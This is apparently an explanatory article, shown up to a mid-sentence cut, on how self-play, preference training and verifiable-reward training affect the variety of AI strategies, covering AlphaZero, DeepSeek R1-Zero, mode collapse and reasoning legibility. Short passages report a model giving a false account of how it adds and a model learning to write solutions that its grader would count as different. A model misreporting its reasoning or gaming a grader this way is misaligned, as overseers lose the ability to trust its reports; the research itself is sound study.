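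### Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside its network. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has both bishops, to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position.

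For each concept, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates the concept's value from the activity in one layer. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They also tried to predict the concepts from the raw board and from an untrained network to see what training had added.

Many of the probes worked well. In a longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a probe partway through the trained network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's prediction of who would win. The values approached those in chess textbooks, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. Since AlphaZero had never seen a human game, this is good evidence that learning chess leads very different learners to some of the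 same concepts, as the contravariance principle predicts.

The match was incomplete. The accuracy of the probe for Stockfish's assessment of threats rose and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. Probes for many concepts were most accurate in early or middle layers, and most of the patterns the researchers found in later layers remain unexplained. A probe shows that information is available in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

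A search for known concepts can't reveal unknown ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started instead from AlphaZero's own choices. For a given position, they compared the line of play that its search preferred with worse alternatives. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity such that

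v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity along a worse one. The direction represents something that the preferred plan has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose one that used as little of the network's activity as possible.

Most of the resulting concepts were of no use, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only teachable concepts, which an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples and apply to new positions. It removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games, and it removed 27.1% of those left. The second filter is a reasonable test of novelty, but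 passing it doesn't establish that no person has ever used the concept.

In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the black king. It can then give up its queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and continue bringing out its other pieces. A grandmaster shown the position chose the more natural move of putting the bishop on a good square at once. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people know the separate ideas involved, but the way AlphaZero combined them seemed new.

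Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn such concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
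| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because the group was tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers ruled out a similar explanation for the network students by training some of them on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, which helped much less, but they had no such comparison group for the grandmasters.

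The study supports the claim that self-play can produce strategies outside ordinary human practice. It also suggests that expert players can find some of these strategies on their own, since they found a quarter of the moves before any teaching.

### Does self-play produce more variety?

These findings compare AlphaZero with people. To measure variety between training runs, McGrath and colleagues trained the program more than once and compared the runs' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Black's two main third moves in it are to bring out a knight or to advance a pawn to attack White's bishop. Many experts now consider the two moves equally good.

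| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn move | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each run strongly preferred one reply, but the runs split evenly between the two. Two replies drawn at random from run 1 differ about 20% of the time, compared with about 93% when one is drawn from run 1 and the other from run 2. Self-play therefore left little variety within each model and a lot between training runs, at least in this position. The preprint also reports that human concepts developed very similarly in a second run, so runs can share much of their chess knowledge and still settle on different moves.

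The first move of the game, however, varied more in AlphaZero's play than in recorded human games. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, where H bits correspond to a choice among 2ᴴ equally likely moves. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits before training, equivalent to choosing equally among all 20 legal moves, to an average of 2.86 bits (about 7 moves) by the end. In human games, it rose from 0.33 bits (about 1.3 moves) before 1800 to 1.87 bits (about 3.7 moves) in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

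AlphaZero thus ended with more varied first moves than top human players, even though it had narrowed its options while people had expanded theirs. The figures aren't directly comparable, though. AlphaZero's probabilities reflect randomness added to its training games to make it explore, and the human figures pool many players, who may each have had a narrow repertoire.

Neither comparison shows that removing human examples increases variety, because McGrath and colleagues did not train a matching set of networks on human games. A network that imitates people might learn to play both replies to the Ruy Lopez in the same proportions as people do. Each such network would then vary its replies more, but networks from different training runs would differ less from one another.

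The chess program Maia shows that imitation can preserve some human variety. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia as a set of networks based on AlphaZero's design, each trained to predict the next move of human players at one skill level. Each network was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on, and the best predicted more than 52% of moves. No version of Stockfish or of Leela, a self-taught program similar to AlphaZero, exceeded about 46% for any group of players. Adding a search for better moves made Maia worse at predicting human moves, although search is essential to AlphaZero's strength.

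A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), uses a single network that accounts for the skill of both players. It predicted moves better than the earlier models for almost all pairings of skill levels. One network can therefore imitate many kinds of player, though its variety is limited to the ways people play.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) turned AlphaZero into a group of players that share one network, with an extra input that selects the player. The training objective rewarded the players for differing from one another as well as for winning. This resembles novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects for new behaviour.

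The players developed different styles and specialized in different openings. As a group they solved more puzzles than AlphaZero, including some of the Penrose positions, which are notoriously hard for chess programs. They also gained 50 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, equivalent to scoring about 57% against AlphaZero. Part of this advantage came from having several players to choose from and using specialists in different openings.

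Ordinary AlphaZero trained without human examples, yet it missed these useful alternatives. This is the most direct evidence that removing human examples does not necessarily increase variety. Self-play allows a program to depart from human strategies, but a reward for winning does not encourage it to keep several good strategies once it has one.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

A language model equivalent of AlphaGo Zero would have to learn without human text. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025, it removed human examples from only one stage. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on a large body of text. Developers normally train such a model on worked examples of reasoning before using reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step.

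*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that training rewarded the model for giving a correct answer and for placing its reasoning between the required markers. Nothing rewarded any particular way of reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

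During training the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. The review describes these behaviours as arising naturally from reinforcement learning. But the base model had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which contains many examples of people checking their work. Reinforcement learning may have made these behaviours more frequent when they were already present, instead of creating them. The Go experiment doesn't have this problem, because AlphaGo Zero began with random weights.

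R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed several languages in one response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the mixing to the base model's training on multiple languages, especially English and Chinese. Mixing languages isn't strong evidence of a non-human strategy, since bilingual people do it too.

To make the reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek built a second model, R1. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the reasoning more readable.

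One explanation is that mixing languages helped the model slightly, perhaps because some steps are easier to express in one language than another. Another is that any additional reward somewhat weakens the incentive to get the answer right. The overall result doesn't show which explanation is right, though either would mean that making the output more readable slightly reduces performance.

The human-style examples don't seem to have made the model weaker overall. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, above R1-Zero's 71.0%, and DeepSeek credits part of the improvement to examples designed with human knowledge. R1 also went through more stages of training, so we can't say how much the examples contributed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the examples also included reasoning from R1-Zero, which people had filtered and corrected.

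In Go, by contrast, the program that started from human games was weaker. Self-play in Go supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage and a clear result for every game. A reward for correct answers to a fixed set of problems provides less guidance, so good examples may be more useful there.

R1-Zero offers little evidence about variety because its benchmark scores don't measure how many different methods it used. Rewarding only correct answers can reduce the variety of solutions a model produces.

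### Can people still follow the reasoning?

Mixed languages are easy to notice, but a model can also write fluent English that omits an important step. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have defined legibility differently. Kirchner and others measured how well a weaker checker could catch bad responses. Emmons and others used an AI judge in place of a person to assess whether a person could read and follow the reasoning.

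The choice of reader affects the result. "25 × 16 = 100 × 4" is a complete explanation for someone who immediately sees that 16 is 4 × 4, but not for a child who knows only long multiplication. A strong AI judge may fill in such gaps automatically and so overestimate how well a weaker reader can follow the reasoning.

Readable reasoning may also have little to do with the model's answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures two properties separately. Reasoning is verifiable if it gives an outside reader enough reliable information to reach the same answer. It is causally important if the model's answer depends on it. The researchers measure this dependence by cutting the reasoning off at earlier and earlier points and recording how the probabilities of the model's possible answers change.

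Suppose a model gives 400 a probability of 95% after writing out its working for 25 × 16. If the probability stays at 95% when the working is removed, the model didn't need it, however clear it was. If the probability drops to 20%, the working mattered. A model might also depend on working that nobody else can interpret.

The study concludes that rewarding correct answers alone does not guarantee either property, and recommends objectives that target them directly. This fits DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero, where it had to add examples and a separate reward to get readable reasoning.

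Hard-to-read reasoning is only weak evidence that a model thinks in a non-human way. A model could use ordinary long multiplication but write down only half the steps. Clear reasoning can also be misleading, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it adds.

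## Does training on human approval narrow what a model says?

DeepSeek could reward R1-Zero automatically because its training problems had known answers. A joke, a poem or a piece of advice has no answer key, so developers train models for such tasks on people's judgments of which answer is better. This training is meant to remove answers that people dislike, but it may also cause mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers.

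### How preference training works

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, followed the usual procedure to train a model that summarizes posts from the discussion site Reddit:

1. The pretrained model learned to imitate the summaries that accompanied about 120,000 posts. This stage is known as supervised fine-tuning.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned to score summaries from about 64,000 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post.
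3. The language model learned to write summaries that earned higher scores. A penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point, the fine-tuned model from step 1.

Without the penalty, the model can drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The last step therefore maximizes

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where y is a possible answer to a given prompt, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities π are from the starting model's probabilities π₀. The best possible result is

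π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here π\*(y) is the probability of answer y after ideal training. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every answer and divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential can make a model almost always give an answer that raters only slightly prefer. On the scale that reward models usually use, raters prefer an answer that scores d higher than another with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 55% of raters prefer one of them. The difference in reward is then about 0.2. With β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the formula multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Its share of the model's outputs rises from 50% to 98%.

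*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a stronger claim by GX-Chen and others that the optimum for this kind of objective has a single peak by construction. The formula allows two equally likely answers, but when β is small, their rewards and starting probabilities have to balance almost exactly.

### A preference for the familiar

If two answers have the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training still reduces variety among equally good answers, because raters favor familiar text and so give these answers unequal rewards. They call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more after encountering them often.

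They model the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y),

where u(y) is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The pretrained model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since that model has learned which text is common. In the formula for π\*, the extra term becomes exp(α log π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Among equally useful answers, the result is

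π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a model has three equally good ways to explain 25 × 16, and α/β is 2. Training then cubes each probability and rescales the results:

| Explanation | Before | Cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| A quarter of 1,600 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The chance that two explanations differ falls from 62% to 36%, even though no method is better than another. So the bias could in principle narrow strategies as well as wording.

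*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how probable each response was according to two pretrained models. If one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of receiving the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

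They also tested five pretrained models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In one dataset, though, GPT-4 had chosen the preferred responses, not people.

These results show that raters tend to prefer more typical text, but this preference may not be a bias. The more typical response in a pair may also be clearer or better organized, even though the pairs were matched on correctness.

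The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimates of α apply to a response's average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole response. With β = 0.05, α/β would be about 0.11 instead of 2, and the probabilities in the example would become 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The narrowing could still be noticeable, because long responses often differ in probability by much larger factors than these three explanations do. But the ratings alone don't establish that typicality bias is a main cause of mode collapse.

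### Models before and after preference training

Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in wording, meaning and logic. They measured wording by counting distinct sequences of words, meaning by how far apart the summaries were in another language model's representations, and logic by how often sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another. The preference-trained model's summaries varied much less than the fine-tuned model's in wording and meaning, but there was no meaningful difference in logic.

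Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The optimization step evidently contributed to this. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, without further training, the chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as before, or more so.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, made the summaries both worse and less varied. According to the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve variety. Real training therefore doesn't simply reach the formula's optimum, which limits how much the formula can explain.

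Preference training reduced variety, but GPT-4, standing in for human raters, preferred the resulting summaries, even for news articles, which were not part of the training. In a separate experiment on following instructions, preference training helped most with unfamiliar, multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in that experiment, but they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

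*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the pretrained, or base, version of Llama 3.1 with four further-trained versions on tasks in which predictability is a disadvantage. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the further-trained models gave 7 far too often, and Meta's chat version gave it most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more than any other number, but its answers were spread much more evenly.

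The models then played rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the larger models, which have 70 billion parameters. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on paired answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
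|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full recipe, with reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The games come closest to measuring strategy, because the best way to play them is to mix moves unpredictably, but they don't show how a model arrives at each move.

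Further training reduced variety within each model and also gave it some human habits. Like the further-trained models, people favor 7 and avoid repeating numbers when they try to make a sequence look random. The models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

West and Potts also held small poetry contests in which people compared poems by the base model and two further-trained models. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality but none for pleasantness. Raters' overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would probably favor pleasant poems and do little for original ones. These results concern content and style, and with only four topics they are suggestive at most.

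In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a model can imitate the differences between individual people. In one task, people twice chose the color they associated with each of 199 words. Suppose half always choose yellow for "optimism" and half always choose blue. One person's two answers never differ, but two people's answers often do. If everyone instead switches at random between yellow and blue, two answers from one person differ as often as answers from two people. The overall mix of colors is the same in both cases, but only the first group contains people with different associations.

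The researchers simulated 150 individuals with each model, for example by giving it a different age, occupation and home town each time. People scored 15.82 on the measure of differences between individuals, and every model scored well below that. Models with preference training scored about half a point lower than models without it. Most of the gap between models and people therefore seems to have existed before preference training.

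In another task, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. People's answers indicated that they often had different concepts, especially of politicians. The models' simulated individuals disagreed with one another at least as much as people did, but they rarely fell into consistent groups. Variety in a model's answers can therefore be noise rather than a range of viewpoints.

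These results concern content and concepts, and they are weaker evidence about human approval than they might seem, because four of the five preference-trained models had learned from AI judgments rather than human ones. The fifth had learned from human judgments, but its untrained counterpart gave too many invalid answers to include. The Gemma models were an exception in some conditions, losing no variety after preference training.

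All the models in these studies are small or old by current standards. The comparisons require a version of each model from before preference training, and the developers of leading commercial models generally keep those versions private. The evidence for a narrowing effect is therefore strongest for models that few people now use.

### Lost variety or lost error?

Some of the lost variety may be bad answers. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers in ten attempts, but only three are good. After preference training, it gives five different answers in ten attempts, all good. The number of different answers has halved, but the number of different good answers has risen from three to five.

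Training on human approval does narrow what a model says. But according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Shypula and others found that among high-quality outputs, preference-tuned models have more diversity than other models. Kirk and colleagues measured variety without separating good summaries from bad ones, so the narrowing they found could partly reflect the loss of poor summaries.

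The random-number test is harder to explain this way. West and Potts discarded invalid outputs, and every number from 0 to 10 is equally acceptable, so a model that usually gives 7 has lost good answers. The poems are a mixed case because the base model wrote the most original ones, but their median rank for overall preference was 10.5 out of 15, so removing them would please most raters.

### Can prompting restore the variety?

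Preference training might leave a model able to produce varied answers but unlikely to do so by default. The obvious test is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but this helps little. West and Potts still found a bias toward 7 after accounting for differences in randomness, and Murthy and colleagues found that high temperatures often just made answers incoherent. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question produced more differences between simulated individuals than raising the temperature or adding personal descriptions did.

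Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical distribution, which contains many jokes.

Across several commercial and open models, this increased a measure of variety in meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 in creative writing. But asking for a plain list already produced much of the gain:

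| | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for probabilities made more difference when human judges rated variety. They rated poems and stories from plain lists as only slightly more varied than those from separate requests, but saw a larger difference when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For jokes, the plain list again produced nearly all the gain in variety.

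*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from adding probabilities to prompts that asked models to list as many correct answers to simple questions as possible. With up to 100 answers, adding them reduced GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2% for one prompt and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% for another. Adding probabilities may help less with factual questions that have a fixed set of answers than with creative writing, which has no complete list to work through.

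Other results suggest that much of a model's variety survives training. Zhang and colleagues tracked the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 through its training stages. With ordinary prompts, its diversity score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after direct preference optimization, but verbalized sampling raised it to about 15%. Preference training had therefore hidden much of the original variety without erasing it. About a third of the base model's diversity was still missing, although a better prompt might recover more.

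Variety that prompting can recover is of limited use if users don't ask for it. A thousand people who each ask for one joke about coffee may still get nearly the same joke. Asking for longer lists also tends to lower the quality of the answers, especially with smaller models.

### Other causes of narrowing

Some changes often attributed to preference training begin earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 45 points, and the version with preference training scored another 36 points lower. In rock paper scissors, preference training accounted for more of the loss, with a drop of 13 points after a drop of 6 from supervised fine-tuning. The smaller models showed the same pattern in both games.

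Imitating demonstrations doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the data they are supposed to match. Supervised fine-tuning can leave too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset, and in these experiments it could bring variety closer to the target whether there was too little or too much beforehand. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.

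The conversation format is another possible cause. Chat models receive each message inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites evidence from Yun and others that these templates reduce diversity. A plausible explanation is that the markers appear in training mainly alongside the standard assistant style, so the markers alone prompt that style. West and Potts used the appropriate format for each model, so some of the difference between their base and chat models could come from the format.

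Developers can also change the objective itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO keeps rare but high-quality responses when selecting training data, Spectrum Tuning trains on a range of valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Like the reward that led Zahavy and colleagues' chess players to develop different styles, CRPO selects partly for departures from the usual answer.

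## Does rewarding only correct answers narrow how a model solves problems?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), every correct answer earns the same reward, so human raters' typicality bias can't affect the reward. Yet several research teams have found that RLVR leaves language models with fewer ways of solving a problem.

### How RLVR changes a model

The model attempts a problem several times, and the optimizer then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. The most common optimizer for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give its central quantity as

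advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model attempts 25 × 16 eight times and gets 400 twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. It applies an attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt, with a limit on how far one update can push the probabilities. A correct attempt therefore reinforces everything the model wrote to reach 400, including its choice of method. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

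### Why one of several correct solutions can win

GRPO is a type of policy gradient method, which means that it changes the model in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. A model with only three possible outputs shows what this does to equally good solutions. It gives correct solution A with probability 0.4, correct solution B with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. It stores a score, called a logit, for each output, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. One exact policy gradient step changes each logit by

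step size × probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward is 0.6, the probability of a correct answer. With a step size of 1, the results are:

| | Probability before | Reward − average | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.400 | +0.4 | +0.16 | 0.469 |
| Solution B | 0.200 | +0.4 | +0.08 | 0.217 |
| Wrong answer | 0.400 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.314 |

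A and B earn the same reward, but A's logit rises twice as much as B's because the model produces A twice as often. A goes from being 2.00 times as likely as B to about 2.17 times as likely.

B still gains in this step, because both solutions take probability from the wrong answer. Once few wrong answers remain, A's probability can grow only if B's falls. If training continues in small steps like this, A is about 4 times as probable as B when 95% of answers are correct, and about 23 times as probable when 99.9% are correct. By then B's probability has fallen to about 4%.

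Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that in a simplified setting, one outcome eventually takes all the probability, even when the rewards are equal. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated a model with three correct outputs, and the output the model initially preferred came to dominate.

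The exact calculation averages over everything the model might produce, whereas real training uses only a few attempts at each problem. A solution with a probability of 20% appears at least once in 97% of groups of 16 attempts. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. A solution that doesn't appear gets no direct reinforcement. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) prove for a similar simplified model that the expected training signal for a solution shrinks toward zero as its probability does. The proof doesn't account for the possibility that training on one solution makes another more probable, which could happen because a language model uses the same weights for many solutions.

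Chance in sampling can also lead a model to favor one of two solutions that start out equally probable. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a model with 300 possible responses, including two sets of 20 correct ones that were equally probable at first. The probabilities of the two sets diverged during training, much as chance can remove one of two equally useful gene variants from a small population. The difference was generally larger when the model made fewer attempts per step.

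Li and colleagues then ran 900 simulations, some of which gave one set a head start. In 92.4% of the 900, one set became so unlikely within 1,000 steps that the model would produce it, on average, less than once per group of attempts. Only 2.6% of those sets recovered over the next 200 steps.

These results suggest that the effect on variety between training runs depends on the starting model. If that model is much more likely to produce one solution than any other, repeated runs should mostly end with it. If two solutions are about equally likely, different runs may settle on different ones by chance, as AlphaZero's did with its replies to the Ruy Lopez.

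### Measuring the variety of correct solutions

Counting the different correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts can be misleading, because a more accurate model has more correct attempts to count. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure pairwise correct-mode diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q²,

where q is the share of correct answers that use a particular solution. In the example above, two-thirds of the correct answers use A and one-third use B, so the diversity is 1 − 4/9 − 1/9, or about 0.44. After the training step it is about 0.43, although accuracy has risen from 60% to 69%. If every correct answer used the same solution, it would be 0.

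The result can also be expressed as an effective number of solutions, 1/Σ q², which is the number of equally common solutions that would give the same diversity. For A and B, it is 1.8 before the training step.

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench, which they released in October 2026. It has five kinds of problem, and for each a program can tell both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses:

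- graph coloring, in which the model colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match;
- Countdown, in which it combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 3, 6 and 9 with either 3 + 6 + 9 or 9 × 6 ÷ 3;
- Python factors, in which it writes a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of several numbers;
- MathIR, in which it chooses steps from a menu to solve an equation;
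- PantryPlan, in which it selects ingredients that satisfy a list of constraints.

In ModeBench, only Countdown and MathIR distinguish different routes to the same answer. In the other three tasks, solutions count as different only if their answers differ, and a model might have found those answers by the same method. ModeBench therefore only partly measures the variety of a model's strategies.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three RLVR methods on each kind of problem. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

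Seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged 1.17 to 1.47 effective solutions. They solved nearly all the problems outside the Python tasks, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the low averages. The gap between the number of valid solutions and the number the models found was widest in the hardest Python tasks they attempted, which average about 355 valid solutions each. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of only 1.34 of these in 512 attempts per problem.

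These figures don't establish that RLVR narrowed the frontier models, because d'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished versions. The wording of the prompts also limited the variety of solutions. When the researchers removed hints from the harder MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more different solutions per eight correct answers.

The frontier models did not all produce the same solutions. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, four attempts from each model together contained more distinct solutions than eight attempts from only one of the two did on average.

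### Strategy and phrasing

A program can't easily recognize the method in an ordinary written solution to a math problem, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people to do it. The study counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry instead of classical geometry.

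Two annotators applied the definition to 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels for 85% of the pairs, so the researchers used it to judge many more solutions. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

Standard measures of diversity did much worse at this. After light rewording, such as changing "y = mx + b" to "mx − y + b = 0", they rated two solutions with the same approach as more different than two solutions with different approaches.

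Lee and colleagues collected 469 problems that each had at least three workable approaches. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on math problems and compared the models on 150 problems from this collection. Besides ordinary GRPO, they tried three methods that add a reward for diversity. The table shows the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions to the same problem:

| | 3B model | 7B model |
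|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO, which rewards differences in meaning as another model represents it | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, rewarding varied text | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, rewarding varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

GRPO reduced the number of approaches by 22% in the smaller model and 10% in the larger one. Over the same training, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 15% to 28% in the smaller model and from 19% to 37% in the larger one. Both models used few approaches even before RLVR, so much of the available variety was already missing.

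None of the diversity rewards restored the original number of approaches, and in the larger model all three left fewer approaches than GRPO alone did. They mostly changed how the model wrote its solutions. About 81% of the increase in DIVER's measure of textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

An alternative is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smaller model, using another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, to group its solutions by approach during training. The trained models ended with only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches by GPT-5.2's count, fewer than after ordinary GRPO. In one version, the number fell by 38% by GPT-5.2's count but by only 18% by Qwen3.5-35B's, which supplied the reward. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that Qwen3.5-35B would count as different.

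### Starting a solution and completing it

A model may use fewer solutions because it no longer starts the others, or because it starts them and then makes mistakes. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) distinguishes between these causes using Countdown problems small enough for a program to list every solution.

One problem is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Two solutions are 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Both begin with "4 ×", so Zhou and Li place them in the same family. The probability that a model solves the problem through a given family is then

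probability of starting in that family × probability of finishing correctly from there.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an optimizer on which GRPO is based, and tracked two measures:

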